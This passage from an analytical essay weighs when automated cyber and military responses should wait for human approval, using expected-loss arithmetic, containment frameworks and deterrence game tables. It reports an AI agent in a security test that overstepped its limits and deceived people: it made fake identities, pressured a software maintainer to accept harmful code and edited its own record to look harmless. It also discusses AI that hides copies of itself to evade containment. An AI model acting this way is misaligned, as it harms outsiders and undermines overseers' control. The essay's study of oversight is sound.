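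The simulation results are also mixed. In the Taiwan exercise described earlier, the human team was more aggressive than the AI. Most automated responders are also very different from a language model playing a president. A program that decides whether to block an intrusion makes a narrower choice, and the aircraft experiments are probably a better guide to how a person would review that choice.

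### Too many requests

Participants in the aircraft experiments made ten decisions, while someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day may have to make hundreds. In SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), the consultant Jason Bloomberg argues that it is exhausting to supervise a large volume of automated work that is rarely wrong, and that attention eventually wanders. People also come to assume that the agent has already handled the matter.

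According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an officer who reviews a list of targets from an AI system can help by noticing one that looks obviously odd, but has no time to go through the intercepted signals and images behind each recommendation. The piece also gives an example without AI, in which Microsoft employed "digital escorts" in the United States to comply with Pentagon restrictions. The escorts carried out changes that engineers in China had prepared for government cloud systems, but often did not understand them, according to a 2025 ProPublica report. More time alone would not have helped the escorts, because they lacked the skill to judge the work.

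The evidence about the best-known military example, a targeting system called Lavender, is disputed. The Cipher Brief relies on reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved the system's targets without being able to check them properly. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds for each decision were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' choice worked much like a pre-authorisation and mattered more than the later approvals.

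Both opinion pieces rely on examples and do not measure how often reviewers approve requests. An approval rate alone would reveal little about how well a reviewer judges. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the requests, but so would one who refused ten harmless requests and approved all the harmful ones. A reviewer who never read anything would approve 100%. Inserting requests known to be harmful and counting how many the reviewer catches would be more informative. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to baggage scans.

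The Cipher Brief calls routine approval the worst of both options, because it slows the system without making it safer. This is true of a software patch that waits for approval while attackers exploit the flaw it would fix, but less true of a strike against another state, because in the chain model a pause could prevent responses even if the approver exercises no judgement.

### The test incident of July 2026

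In a recent incident, a person at a decision point withstood deliberate manipulation by an AI agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

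The most serious of these actions came from an agent that tried to get harmful code accepted into an open-source software project. A change to such a project normally takes effect only after a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the code, approves it. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

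AISI found no evidence of resulting harm in the real world, but warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. One refusal is also weak evidence about maintainers in general. The circumstances were fairly favourable, since a maintainer can usually take days over a change, read the code itself and refuse a stranger with little consequence. An officer with a minute to approve a countermeasure has none of these advantages.

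The people who ran the test took much longer to notice the problem than to respond to it. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but security monitoring didn't raise the alert until the morning of 28 July, when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. An automatic shutdown triggered by the same alert would have saved at most that hour, whereas earlier detection could have saved up to three days. AISI now plans to monitor its evaluations as they run, with the ability to block actions that go beyond the test.

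### When approval is a judgement

A reviewer needs few enough requests to examine each one. The lists of forbidden and permitted actions described earlier help, since only cases on neither list reach a person. But a reviewer who sees three real cases a year will be out of practice. Exercises with planted false alarms would help, provided the reviewer can't tell them from real alarms and approving a response doesn't trigger it.

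The reviewer also needs enough time and skill for the particular decision. If there is too little time, The Cipher Brief recommends slowing the system or narrowing its task until a person can review its decisions properly. If neither is possible, the organisation should admit that the decision is automatic and design its controls accordingly. This advice is sensible because nominal approval can discourage people from building other safeguards.

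More time helps little if all the evidence comes from the system that raised the alarm. In *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, a short commentary on the AISI incident, Neely (2026) argues that approvers need context independent of the agent's own account. A practical test is whether a piece of evidence would look different if the alarm were false. Petrov's radar passes this test because it would have shown incoming missiles in a real attack. A summary that the same AI wrote to justify its recommendation mostly fails it. So does a missing friend-or-foe signal if the equipment often breaks down.

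Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse. A formal right to refuse is not enough if using it breaks protocol, as it did for Petrov, or if superiors punish a mistaken refusal more harshly than a mistaken approval. Officers who expect such treatment will approve doubtful strikes to protect themselves. Reviewers should be judged on how they used the evidence they had at the time, whatever the outcome. This should apply even when they refuse to respond to a real attack, because a reviewer as good as the cadets would still sometimes make that mistake.

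## Which responses can afford to wait?

Even a reviewer as good as the West Point cadets needs time to reach a judgement, and an attacker can use that time. Human approval is worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the delay and the reviewer's own mistakes. This depends on the response as well as the reviewer, so an organisation may sensibly require approval for some responses and automate others.

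### A test for waiting

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine. If the alarm is false, an automatic response does harm *W*, and a reviewer would prevent it with probability *v*. Waiting therefore saves (1 − *p*)*vW* on average. If the alarm is genuine, the reviewer wrongly refuses the response with probability *m*, which leads to a loss *M*, and otherwise approves it late, which leads to a loss *L*. Both losses are relative to an immediate response. Waiting is better than responding automatically when

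(1 − *p*)*vW* > *p*[(1 − *m*)*L* + *mM*]

Suppose a company can either isolate one of its own servers or strike the network that an attack seems to come from. In both cases *p* is 0.3, *v* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.05. The other numbers are also invented, and could stand for thousands of dollars.

| Response | *W* | *L* | *M* | Waiting saves | Waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating its own server | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5.6 | 315 |
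| Striking another party's network | 10,000 | 200 | 500 | 5,600 | 64.5 |

For the server, waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 but adds one of 0.3 × (0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 2,000) = 315, so the company should isolate it automatically. For the strike, waiting prevents far more loss than it adds, so a person should approve it first. *L* is lower for the strike because the company can protect itself in other ways while it waits, such as by isolating the server.

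The reviewer's quality hardly affects either answer. With the cadets' estimated rates (*v* = 0.69 and *m* = 0.12), waiting on the server would prevent losses of 4.8 and cause losses of 336, while waiting on the strike would prevent losses of 4,830 and cause losses of 71.

Only a large change in the other numbers would reverse the answers. The company should wait before isolating the server if fewer than one alarm in 130 were genuine, or if a mistaken isolation would cost more than 562.5, as it might if the server held a hospital's drug records. Faster approval would not be enough, because even if the reviewer answered instantly, wrongful refusals would cost 30 on average, more than the 5.6 the reviewer saves.

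The strike should be automatic if *p* is above 97.4%, if *L* is above about 19,600, or if *W* is below about 115. A faster opponent would raise *L*, but *L* would have to rise almost a hundredfold to reach that threshold. *W* may be less certain than *L*. Lohn (2025) reports in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that many writers argue the effects of cyber attacks have historically been small and reversible, although he adds that this may understate the value of the information attackers collect. If *W* were only 100, waiting would save 56 and lose 64.5, so the company should strike automatically.

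However, if the other party also responds automatically, *W* has to include the harm from the escalation chain. If the chain averages ten responses, as in the earlier model, and each does 100 in harm, *W* is 1,000. Waiting then avoids 560 in harm, and approval is better again.

The test compares automatic responses with approved ones but omits a third option, never responding. With the original numbers, an automatic strike costs the company 7,000 on average, a strike after approval about 1,460, and never striking 150. Approval costs more than never striking because the reviewer still lets through a fifth of wrong strikes, and each costs far more than a justified strike gains. Approval would cost less only if the reviewer stopped nearly 99% of wrong strikes, or if an unanswered real attack cost more than about 5,100. For the server, never responding is the worst of the three options, at 600.

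### The case for machine-speed defence

In March 2026, several security chiefs argued for automatic defence at the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity meeting in San Francisco. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said that a human in the loop is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", meaning one that AI agents carry out. He said attackers used to need more than ten minutes to move from the first computer they compromised to others, and now need less than 30 seconds (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*). The engineer in the first section's example took eleven minutes to approve a response, which used to be roughly fast enough to stop an intruder from spreading but is now too slow.

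A report by Google's security firm Mandiant found that the median time before an intruder passes access on for further action had fallen from eight hours to 22 seconds (cited in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Godfrey (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, describes this as the time one criminal group takes to hand over to another. The figure does not measure how soon the second group does any damage, which determines *L*.

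Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, argued that human review won't work at scale, and said companies already rely least on the controls that depend on people. PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, said his company has removed the human where it has "100% certainty" that a pattern of activity is harmful. If *p* really is 1, waiting for approval can only do damage. But attackers who learn the pattern could imitate it to make the company block its own customers, and the pattern's past accuracy would then be a poor guide.

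Google sells automatic defences, so it has an interest in the argument, whereas Vodafone and PayPal speak as users. All three were mainly discussing how a company defends its own systems, where the test also favours automation, and their argument doesn't extend to striking back.

Other people at the conference were more cautious. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx told IT Brew (*Will humans always be in the loop?*) that many organisations' security is not mature enough for them to hire more staff, let alone put AI in control. David Boda, of the British building society Nationwide, would not let an agent lead his defence today, but thinks he should prepare for it because organised crime will use the technology. VentureBeat also compared Cisco's and CrowdStrike's approaches and found that neither company had reconciled human oversight with machine-speed response. No vendor it examined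 had announced a ready-made record of how AI agents normally behave. Without such a record, a detector will probably flag more harmless activity as an attack, which lowers *p*.

Randall Degges of the software company Snyk suggested that a company decide when to remove the human by logging the AI's decisions, having a person judge whether they would have decided the same way, and automating as agreement approaches 100%. The weakness of this method is that it counts every mistake equally. Suppose the person disagrees with ten decisions in a thousand, and is right each time. Agreement is 99% whether the ten mistakes are server isolations, which do 100 units of harm in total, or strikes, which do 100,000. A company would do better to estimate the harm from the disagreements, and to record the person's answer before showing them the AI's.

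The time available also differs between containment and repair. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the publication of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The Clock projects that it will fall to an hour later in 2026 and a minute by 2028. Ten minutes for a person to approve a patch is less than 1% of a day but a sixth of an hour, so human review could soon take up much more of the time available.

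AI can also make the reviewer faster. Godfrey writes that an analyst takes 30 minutes on average to assess an alert and that an agent can cut this to five. These are a vendor's figures, and five minutes is still ten times the 30 seconds an intruder needs. Faster review would help more with countermeasures, which can often wait five minutes.

### Pre-authorising actions that someone can undo

A common proposal is to pre-authorise reversible actions and hold the rest for a person to approve. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls the pre-authorised set an "action envelope". A supervisor can halt the system and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. The envelope could include slowing a burst of log-in attempts, diverting a flood of hostile traffic, or quarantining a computer that is sending out data. If an action outside the envelope can't wait for approval, the machine is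 not allowed to take it. In the example above, not striking would have done the least harm.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of five criteria because it "converts an error into a cost". The others are how much harm a mistake would do, how much time there is compared with what a competent reviewer needs, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can influence the evidence. The waiting test omits the last criterion. It treats *p* as fixed, even though an opponent might fake the trigger, as with PayPal's patterns.

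Ghanem also predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample of them afterwards will catch more mistakes than asking a person to approve each one. This is plausible given how attention declines, but he presents it as a hypothesis and has not tested it. Checking afterwards also helps only with mistakes that someone can still correct.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a defence system built on this principle. The system can take only reversible actions on its own, such as isolating an email or ending a live session, and it needs a person's approval to wipe data or destroy a log-in credential. For every action it proposes, it must write an undo script that an analyst can run with one click. Before it runs a containment command, it tests the command on a simulated copy of the network. This should stop it from, for example, quarantining the only DNS server, which computers use to find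 one another by name. The simulation can reduce *W* by revealing side effects, but it can't show whether the alarm is genuine.

Reversible actions usually have a low *W*, but there are exceptions in both directions. Ghanem would let a system isolate a live server by itself only if there is a tested way to restore the server automatically. If an engineer had to restore it by hand, a mistake would cost 50 rather than 10. Waiting would then save 28 but cost 315, so the company should still automate. Destroying a stolen password is irreversible but nearly harmless, since its owner can choose a new one. Someone can reconnect a hospital's network in seconds, but can't undo what happened to patients while it was disconnected.

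It often helps to split a response in two. The system can suspend a stolen password at once, and a person can decide later whether to destroy it. Suspending the password stops the thief as quickly as destroying it would. Immediately blocking traffic from an attacker's network also reduces the harm the attacker can do while a person decides whether to strike that network.

Even a reversible action needs somebody to decide when to reverse it. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes another automatic defence system, points out that lifting a restriction too early lets the attacker back in with the stolen credential, while keeping it becomes more and more expensive. If a mistaken isolation costs 10 an hour, its total cost passes the threshold of 562.5 after about 56 hours, less than the time between Friday evening and Monday morning. A restriction that expires automatically limits this cost but may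 readmit a real intruder. The engineer who would have approved the isolation should therefore review it soon afterwards.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt further limits from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under specified conditions. They would authorise automatic cyber defence only if a person can interrupt the actions, the actions are bounded and recoverable, and records allow someone to reconstruct what happened. The records have to reveal tampering, because an attacker who controls the system could otherwise edit them unnoticed. The records also let people check whether the envelope still fits the cases that arise. Ghanem reserves any change to the envelope for people, which would prevent the gradual growth of permissions described earlier.

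In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners published similar advice on AI agents in general, which recommends starting with low-risk tasks. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the guidance also recommends meaningful human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions. The Cipher Brief would also distinguish between contained and uncontained effects. An action that is easy to undo may still affect people outside the organisation.

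### Circuit breakers and graduated escalation

Gruetzemacher instead divides responses by the cause of the incident. His framework separates catastrophic losses of control over AI into accidents and adversarial incidents. In an accident, nothing is working against the people who respond. For example, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to what people do.

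For accidents, he proposes circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. They should work because the trouble stops once the systems can no longer affect one another. Against an adversary, he proposes the separately authorised, increasingly harsh measures mentioned earlier, which stay in force until people verify that the threat is gone. He divides both kinds of response into three classes.

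| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Authorised steps against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one facility | Kill switches, speed limits on automated decisions, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using another AI against the system |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks | Shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, international action |
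| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production |

Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive. He makes an exception for extreme cases in which people can no longer carry out containment themselves. This fits the waiting test, since *W* is enormous in Class 2, but in the exceptional case there may be nobody left to approve a response.

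He also proposes that each class of containment be triggered by incidents that threaten roughly as much damage as the containment would do. This works if the alarm is certain to be genuine. If the chance is only 30%, the expected benefit is 30% of the damage a genuine incident would do, so that damage would have to be more than three times what containment causes for containment to be worthwhile. Gruetzemacher deals with this separately, by requiring very high confidence before any Class 2 shutdown.

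### When nobody knows the cause

The choice between a circuit breaker and escalation depends on whether the incident is accidental or adversarial. People may not know which it is when the alert arrives, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't include a way to tell. The AISI test in July 2026 was ambiguous. An agent created fake identities and edited its own record, as an adversary would, but it was working on a hacking challenge its testers had set.

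For a small incident, isolating the affected system is reasonable whether the cause is accidental or adversarial, so the uncertainty matters mainly when someone has to decide whether to switch the system back on. A circuit breaker is meant to allow a quick restart after an accident, but after an adversarial incident a restart could cause the same problem again. Gruetzemacher also warns that the system may have hidden dormant copies of itself on other devices.

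Suppose there is a 10% chance that the incident is adversarial, that restarting an adversarial system would do 1,000 units of harm, and that each hour offline does 10 units. An automatic restart then does 100 units of harm on average, so keeping the system off for up to ten hours is worthwhile if an investigation can find the cause in that time. The isolation can be automatic, but a person should approve the restart. Restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" for diagnosis, as Gruetzemacher suggests, would reduce the harm from the delay.

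Automatic isolation seems the better default unless there is already evidence of copies elsewhere. If investigators watch the system for an hour instead, it may make more copies, and if the cause turns out to be an accident, they will have let the damage continue for nothing. But closer monitoring is the mildest step against an adversary, and a sudden shutdown would reveal that people had noticed. If the system has already made copies, investigators may learn more by watching it first.

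Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) classify losses of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. People can use this classification without knowing the cause, which could be either misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction. They can get some evidence of how hard the activity is to interrupt by trying a small containment step, such as disconnecting the affected computers. If the activity continues, they have reason to move to a stronger measure whatever the cause. If it stops, an accident becomes a more likely explanation, but an adversary might also stop on purpose to get an early restart.

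### Containment that harms outsiders

Automatic containment is attractive because a mistake usually harms only the organisation that made it, but a mistaken network shutdown harms others too. Suppose an operator can stop an incident by disconnecting a region. Its own costs are the same as for the server above, but its customers also lose 2,000. If the operator counts only its own losses, waiting saves 5.6 and costs 315, so it will automate the shutdown. If it counts its customers' losses too, waiting saves about 1,126, so the shutdown should need approval. Even with approval, the shutdown should probably not happen, because the customers lose 2,000 even if the alarm is genuine, which is as much as the operator would lose if nobody responded.

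This is a problem for Gruetzemacher's Class 1, which would let a circuit breaker split a national network after an accident. He expects that disruptions lasting days could cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend on digital systems. A mistaken split of that length would clearly fail the test, but a short one might not. If a ten-minute disconnection cost the customers 20 rather than 2,000, *W* would be 30 and waiting would save only about 17. The operator could then disconnect the region automatically for ten minutes, exempting emergency calls, while an authorised person decides whether to extend the disconnection.

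If nobody answers within the ten minutes, the network should normally reconnect, because the disconnection harms outsiders more the longer it lasts. Several people should have the authority to extend the disconnection, so that silencing one official does not end it.

Outsiders can agree to the terms of a shutdown beforehand, through contracts or legislation, even though they can't agree to it in the seconds before it happens. Gruetzemacher wants governments to negotiate protocols in advance for disconnecting infrastructure across borders. He also recommends stronger supplies of food, medicine and power, so that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown when they need one. Such preparations would also lower *W*, so more forms of containment could safely be automatic.

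## When can a state require human approval whatever its rival does?

In the waiting test, the loss from delay is a fixed number, but between two states it depends partly on the rival. Ten minutes of review may do little harm if the other side's officers are also reviewing, and a great deal if its systems respond in seconds. A state that wants to require approval on its own needs to know whether it would still be better off doing so if the rival's responses stayed automatic.

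In this two-player game, each state decides before any crisis whether a certain kind of response will require a person's approval or happen automatically. Neither can see the other's decision. Each combination of choices has a value for a state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The values are invented, and account for the harm from real attacks and from false alarms on both sides.

### Three payoff tables

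A secure state can respond effectively even after its rival attacks first. Its main worry is a mistaken response, either its own or its rival's.

| Secure state | Rival waits | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 4 | 3 |
| It automates | 2 | 1 |

Waiting gives the secure state 4 points rather than 2 if its rival waits, and 3 rather than 1 if its rival automates. The rival's automation lowers the state's score by one point, but automating in reply would lower it by two more. The state can therefore require approval without knowing what its rival will choose.

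A wary state also does best when both wait, but it does worst if it waits alone, perhaps because a fast attack could destroy the forces it would respond with.

| Wary state | Rival waits | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 4 | 1 |
| It automates | 3 | 2 |

Let *r* be the probability that the rival waits. Waiting is worth 4*r* + 1(1 − *r*) = 1 + 3*r* on average, and automating is worth 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*) = 2 + *r*. Waiting is better when 1 + 3*r* > 2 + *r*, which means *r* > 1/2.

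This threshold depends on the size of the values as well as their order. If waiting alone were worth −7, because the state might not survive it, *r* would have to be above 0.9. Two wary states may both wait or both automate, because each does what it expects the other to do. Both would prefer that they both wait, but neither can bring that about alone.

A state tempted to skip human approval gains from acting faster than a rival that waits for it. For example, the faster state could disable the rival's forces before anyone there approved a reply.

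| Tempted state | Rival waits | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 3 | 1 |
| It automates | 4 | 2 |

A tempted state scores one point more by automating than by waiting, whatever its rival does. Two tempted states are therefore in the prisoner's dilemma again. Both will automate and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited. Even certainty that the rival will wait doesn't help, because automating scores highest when the rival waits.

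### What decides which table applies

For nuclear forces, the most important question is whether a state can still retaliate after a first strike, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. Horowitz and colleagues argued that the more a country fears for this ability, the more attractive it will find risky forms of automation. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that this may be why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks. Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. He thinks automation might also tempt North Korea or even Pakistan. Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet of how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems, so this is a prediction.

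Governments can also have domestic reasons to automate. Horowitz points out that autocratic leaders often distrust their own soldiers, and machines would let a few loyalists control large forces. A wary state with such a rival should assume a lower *r*, even if the rival's forces are safe from attack.

How much a delay of a few minutes matters depends on whether the state's forces would survive an attack. During a missile's half-hour flight between the United States and Russia, a state whose forces will survive gains little by replying after one minute instead of twenty, but a state whose missiles are the target may lose them if it waits too long.

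Horowitz's earlier "When Speed Kills" looked at how faster operations and weaker human control might affect deterrence, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. In his 2026 article, he explains that leaders might fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch as soon as sensors detect signs of an attack, or authorize commanders in advance to launch.

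He also gives reasons for doubt. War plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, and faster detection could give leaders more time to consider a warning. NTI's *Risky Business* also reports his point that fighting at machine speed can lead to a quicker loss as well as a quicker win. A state therefore wouldn't necessarily gain by automating just because it could act faster.

### The fear of surprise attack

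The answer also depends on whether striking first gives an advantage. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. His example, in the version included in *The strategy of conflict* (1980), is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

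Schelling gives peace a value of 1 for each side. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Suppose the other side will attack by mistake or irrationally with probability *P*. Holding back is then worth (1 − *P*) − *hP*, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so holding back is better when *P* is below 1 − *h*. A state can tolerate a risk of up to 50% that the other side will attack if a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, but only up to 10% if it is worth 90% as much.

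The wary state's choice follows the same arithmetic as Schelling's general condition, which compares what a state loses by attacking needlessly with what it loses by failing to attack when the other side does. The wary state loses 4 − 3 = 1 by automating needlessly and 2 − 1 = 1 by waiting against an automatic rival. Because these losses are equal, the threshold is one half. An automatic response to a false alarm is an attack as far as the rival is concerned, although automating a response is not itself an attack.

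Schelling found that fear doesn't build up between calm, calculating players who both know the basic risks. Either those risks are enough to make one side attack at once, or both sides hold back. But fear can build up if each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A side that becomes more afraid will act on weaker evidence, so it misses fewer real attacks but responds to more false alarms. The other side then has more to fear and may lower its own standard of evidence. Removing a competent reviewer has much the same effect as lowering that standard, so a state that removes one in a crisis gives its rival a better reason to remove its own.

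The political scientist Robert Jervis described the wider problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive automated responses are often hard to tell apart. Software that only isolates its owner's computers threatens nobody, but from outside it may look the same as software that also strikes back.

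### The dispute over taking missiles off alert

The United States and Russia have long faced a similar choice over nuclear missiles. Both can launch on warning, firing their own missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the incoming missiles land. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) explains that this protects even vulnerable missiles from a first strike, but forces leaders to decide quickly based on whatever information their early-warning system provides. A false warning is the hardest kind of accident to recognise, because the procedures run exactly as they would in a real attack.

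De-alerting means making missiles slower to launch, for instance by removing the warheads or keeping submarines out of range of their targets. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, argued that the United States should take its land-based missiles off alert without waiting for Russia, because an attacker could not destroy its submarines at sea and it would still have a strong deterrent. In this argument, the United States is a secure state. The same step would have been riskier for Russia, which had fewer weapons that would survive a first strike.

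Critics of de-alerting fear that two countries with their missiles off alert would race to restore them in a crisis. The country that finished first could strike while the other's missiles were still unready, so each would have a reason to start early and would be alarmed to see the other start. The Union's proposal would remove rapid launch from American plans, so American missiles would not go back on alert in a crisis. That would prevent an American rush, provided that leaders kept to the plan under pressure.

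Podvig accepts that such a race could happen, but argues that it comes from making de-alerting visible. If a rival can't see that missiles are off alert, it also can't see anybody putting them back on alert, so he prefers measures that nobody outside can detect. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, his shorter case for unilateral action, he points out that a submarine out of range can't take part in a hasty launch, whether or not the other side knows where it is. The rival has to assume that the submarine is ready to fire, but Podvig sees no harm in this because the purpose is to prevent accidents rather than to disarm.

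Such measures also need no treaty with inspections. Podvig thought this important because both governments had grown reluctant to negotiate limits. It matters more now that New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, has expired, in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

The core of Podvig's argument applies well to AI-triggered responses. A reviewer can stop a false alarm whether or not the rival knows about the reviewer, as was true of B's reviewer in the chain model.

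The critics' argument applies less directly to human approval. Outsiders usually can't see an officer change a software setting, so a state will rarely start a race because it has seen its rival begin. But the change takes seconds, whereas a submarine may need days to return within range. A state that merely suspects its rival of switching to automatic responses can switch at once. Podvig makes a similar objection to political decisions not to launch on warning, because they leave the technical capability in place and leaders could reverse them as soon as a warning looked serious.

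A state could make the approval requirement harder to remove by building it into the hardware of each launcher, or by requiring two officials in different places to agree to the change and then wait a day. This suits a secure state, which has nothing to gain from switching to automatic responses in a crisis. A wary state might regret it if it learned that its rival had done so.

Secrecy also suits secure states better than wary ones. Two wary states will both wait only if each thinks the other will probably wait, and hidden restraint does not raise *r*. They need believable evidence of each other's restraint, even though this might also make any later reversal visible. The race that critics warn about is therefore still a danger for wary states, and hiding the measure does not fully remove it.

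Podvig and Horowitz also disagree about whether better sensors would help. Podvig notes that the Soviet military never trusted its early-warning system enough to launch on its reports alone. American operators had a much better system, so they might be less likely to question a false report. Podvig therefore opposed American help to repair Russia's system and favored helping Russia change its procedures so that it relied less on early warning. Horowitz is more hopeful that faster detection would give leaders time to think.

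Both effects are plausible, but a good detector backed by a second, independent source of evidence seems better than a bad detector that everyone distrusts. In 1995, Russian radars detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway, and the alarm apparently reached the country's political leaders before the command system stopped the alert without a launch. This incident shows that a warning can go far up the chain of command and still end safely, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

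### How a state can change its own table

A wary state can improve its position without any change by its rival if it makes itself harder to disable. If this raised the value of waiting alone from 1 to 2.5, waiting would be better whatever the rival did. The protection would presumably help less when both sides automate, since a fast response already limits the damage. Even if the value of both automating rose from 2 to 2.2, waiting would still be better. If the value of waiting alone rose only to 1.5, that would still help, because the state should then wait if *r* is above one third.

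A state can usually require human approval whatever its rival does by having forces that would survive an attack. In his magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". Enough weapons must be left after an attack, and a smaller arsenal may leave too few. Schelling warned that limits on missile numbers could look quite different once surprise attack is taken seriously. Podvig calculated that if the United States and Russia each cut their alert forces to about 500 warheads, fewer Russian missiles would probably survive a first strike than in 2005. Russia could have done more for its security by moving warheads to submarines and sending the submarines on patrol more often, although he thought it extremely unlikely that Russia would do this.

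AI may make it harder for missile launchers and submarines to survive an attack. Horowitz describes how drones could follow mobile missile launchers on land, and how sensors in narrow seas could detect passing submarines. But an attacker would have to find nearly all the launchers at once, send their positions to its forces, and hit them before they moved. Following submarines in real time would also be difficult, because underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. A state that wrongly believes its submarines are exposed may still act like a wary state. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, add that new technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, which could give states a reason to strike first.

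Weapons that survive an attack are little use if nobody can order their launch. A government that expects to lose contact with its forces has a reason to act before that happens. Backup command links reduce this pressure, especially if several people in different places are authorized to approve a response. The Soviet Union tried a riskier solution called Perimeter. According to most accounts that Horowitz cites, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

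Perimeter could have let leaders wait, because killing them would not have prevented retaliation. But its rule came close to treating their silence as approval, so a false detection combined with a broken communication link could have led to nuclear war. Adding communication links makes silence less likely and still leaves the decision to a person with the proper authority.

Hardened networks also give officials more time to respond to cyber attacks. If an attack on a power company's computers would black out a region for a month, a government will feel pressure to strike back quickly to try to stop it. If engineers can restore power within an hour from offline backups, or run the grid by hand, officials can use that hour to find out who was responsible. Governments could also separate nuclear command networks from conventional ones. Horowitz warns that shared networks could put nuclear systems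 at risk even in a purely conventional war.

Some forms of protection can alarm a rival rather than reassure it. Missile defences that cover a whole country would weaken the rival's ability to retaliate, so they could look like preparation for a first strike. Offline backups and spare command links are less likely to cause that fear, though every form of protection carries some risk of it.

Protection alone is not enough to make waiting a tempted state's better choice whatever its rival does. If protection raises the value of waiting while the rival automates from 1 to 2.5, waiting becomes better in that case. But if the rival waits, automating is still better, by 4 to 3. The remaining temptation comes from the rival's weakness. Schelling suggests that a state can benefit from visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise, or even from paying to improve its enemy's alert system.

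Suppose a surprise attack is worth 0.5, and there is a 60% chance that the other side will attack irrationally. For a state that can achieve surprise, attacking is worth 0.2 and holding back is worth 0.1, so it attacks. The other side foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0. The state would do better if it could not achieve surprise, because attacking would then be worth 0, and it would hold back and get 0.1.

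A military would be reluctant to give up an option that might be useful in a war, but there is a precedent for doing so. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States at times during the Cold War designed its nuclear forces to favor stability over the ability to win a nuclear war.

### When approval of each action is unaffordable

Some attacks leave too little time for a human to approve a response, however well a state protects itself. The Phalanx is a gun system on US Navy ships that serves as a last defence against incoming missiles. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) uses it to show how shrinking reaction times could turn a human supervisor into a liability. Suppose a ship detects a missile six kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The crew has 20 seconds before it hits. If a sailor needs 15 seconds to assess the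 alarm and approve firing, the gun has five seconds left to stop the missile. At twice the speed, the missile would hit after 10 seconds, before the sailor could approve firing.

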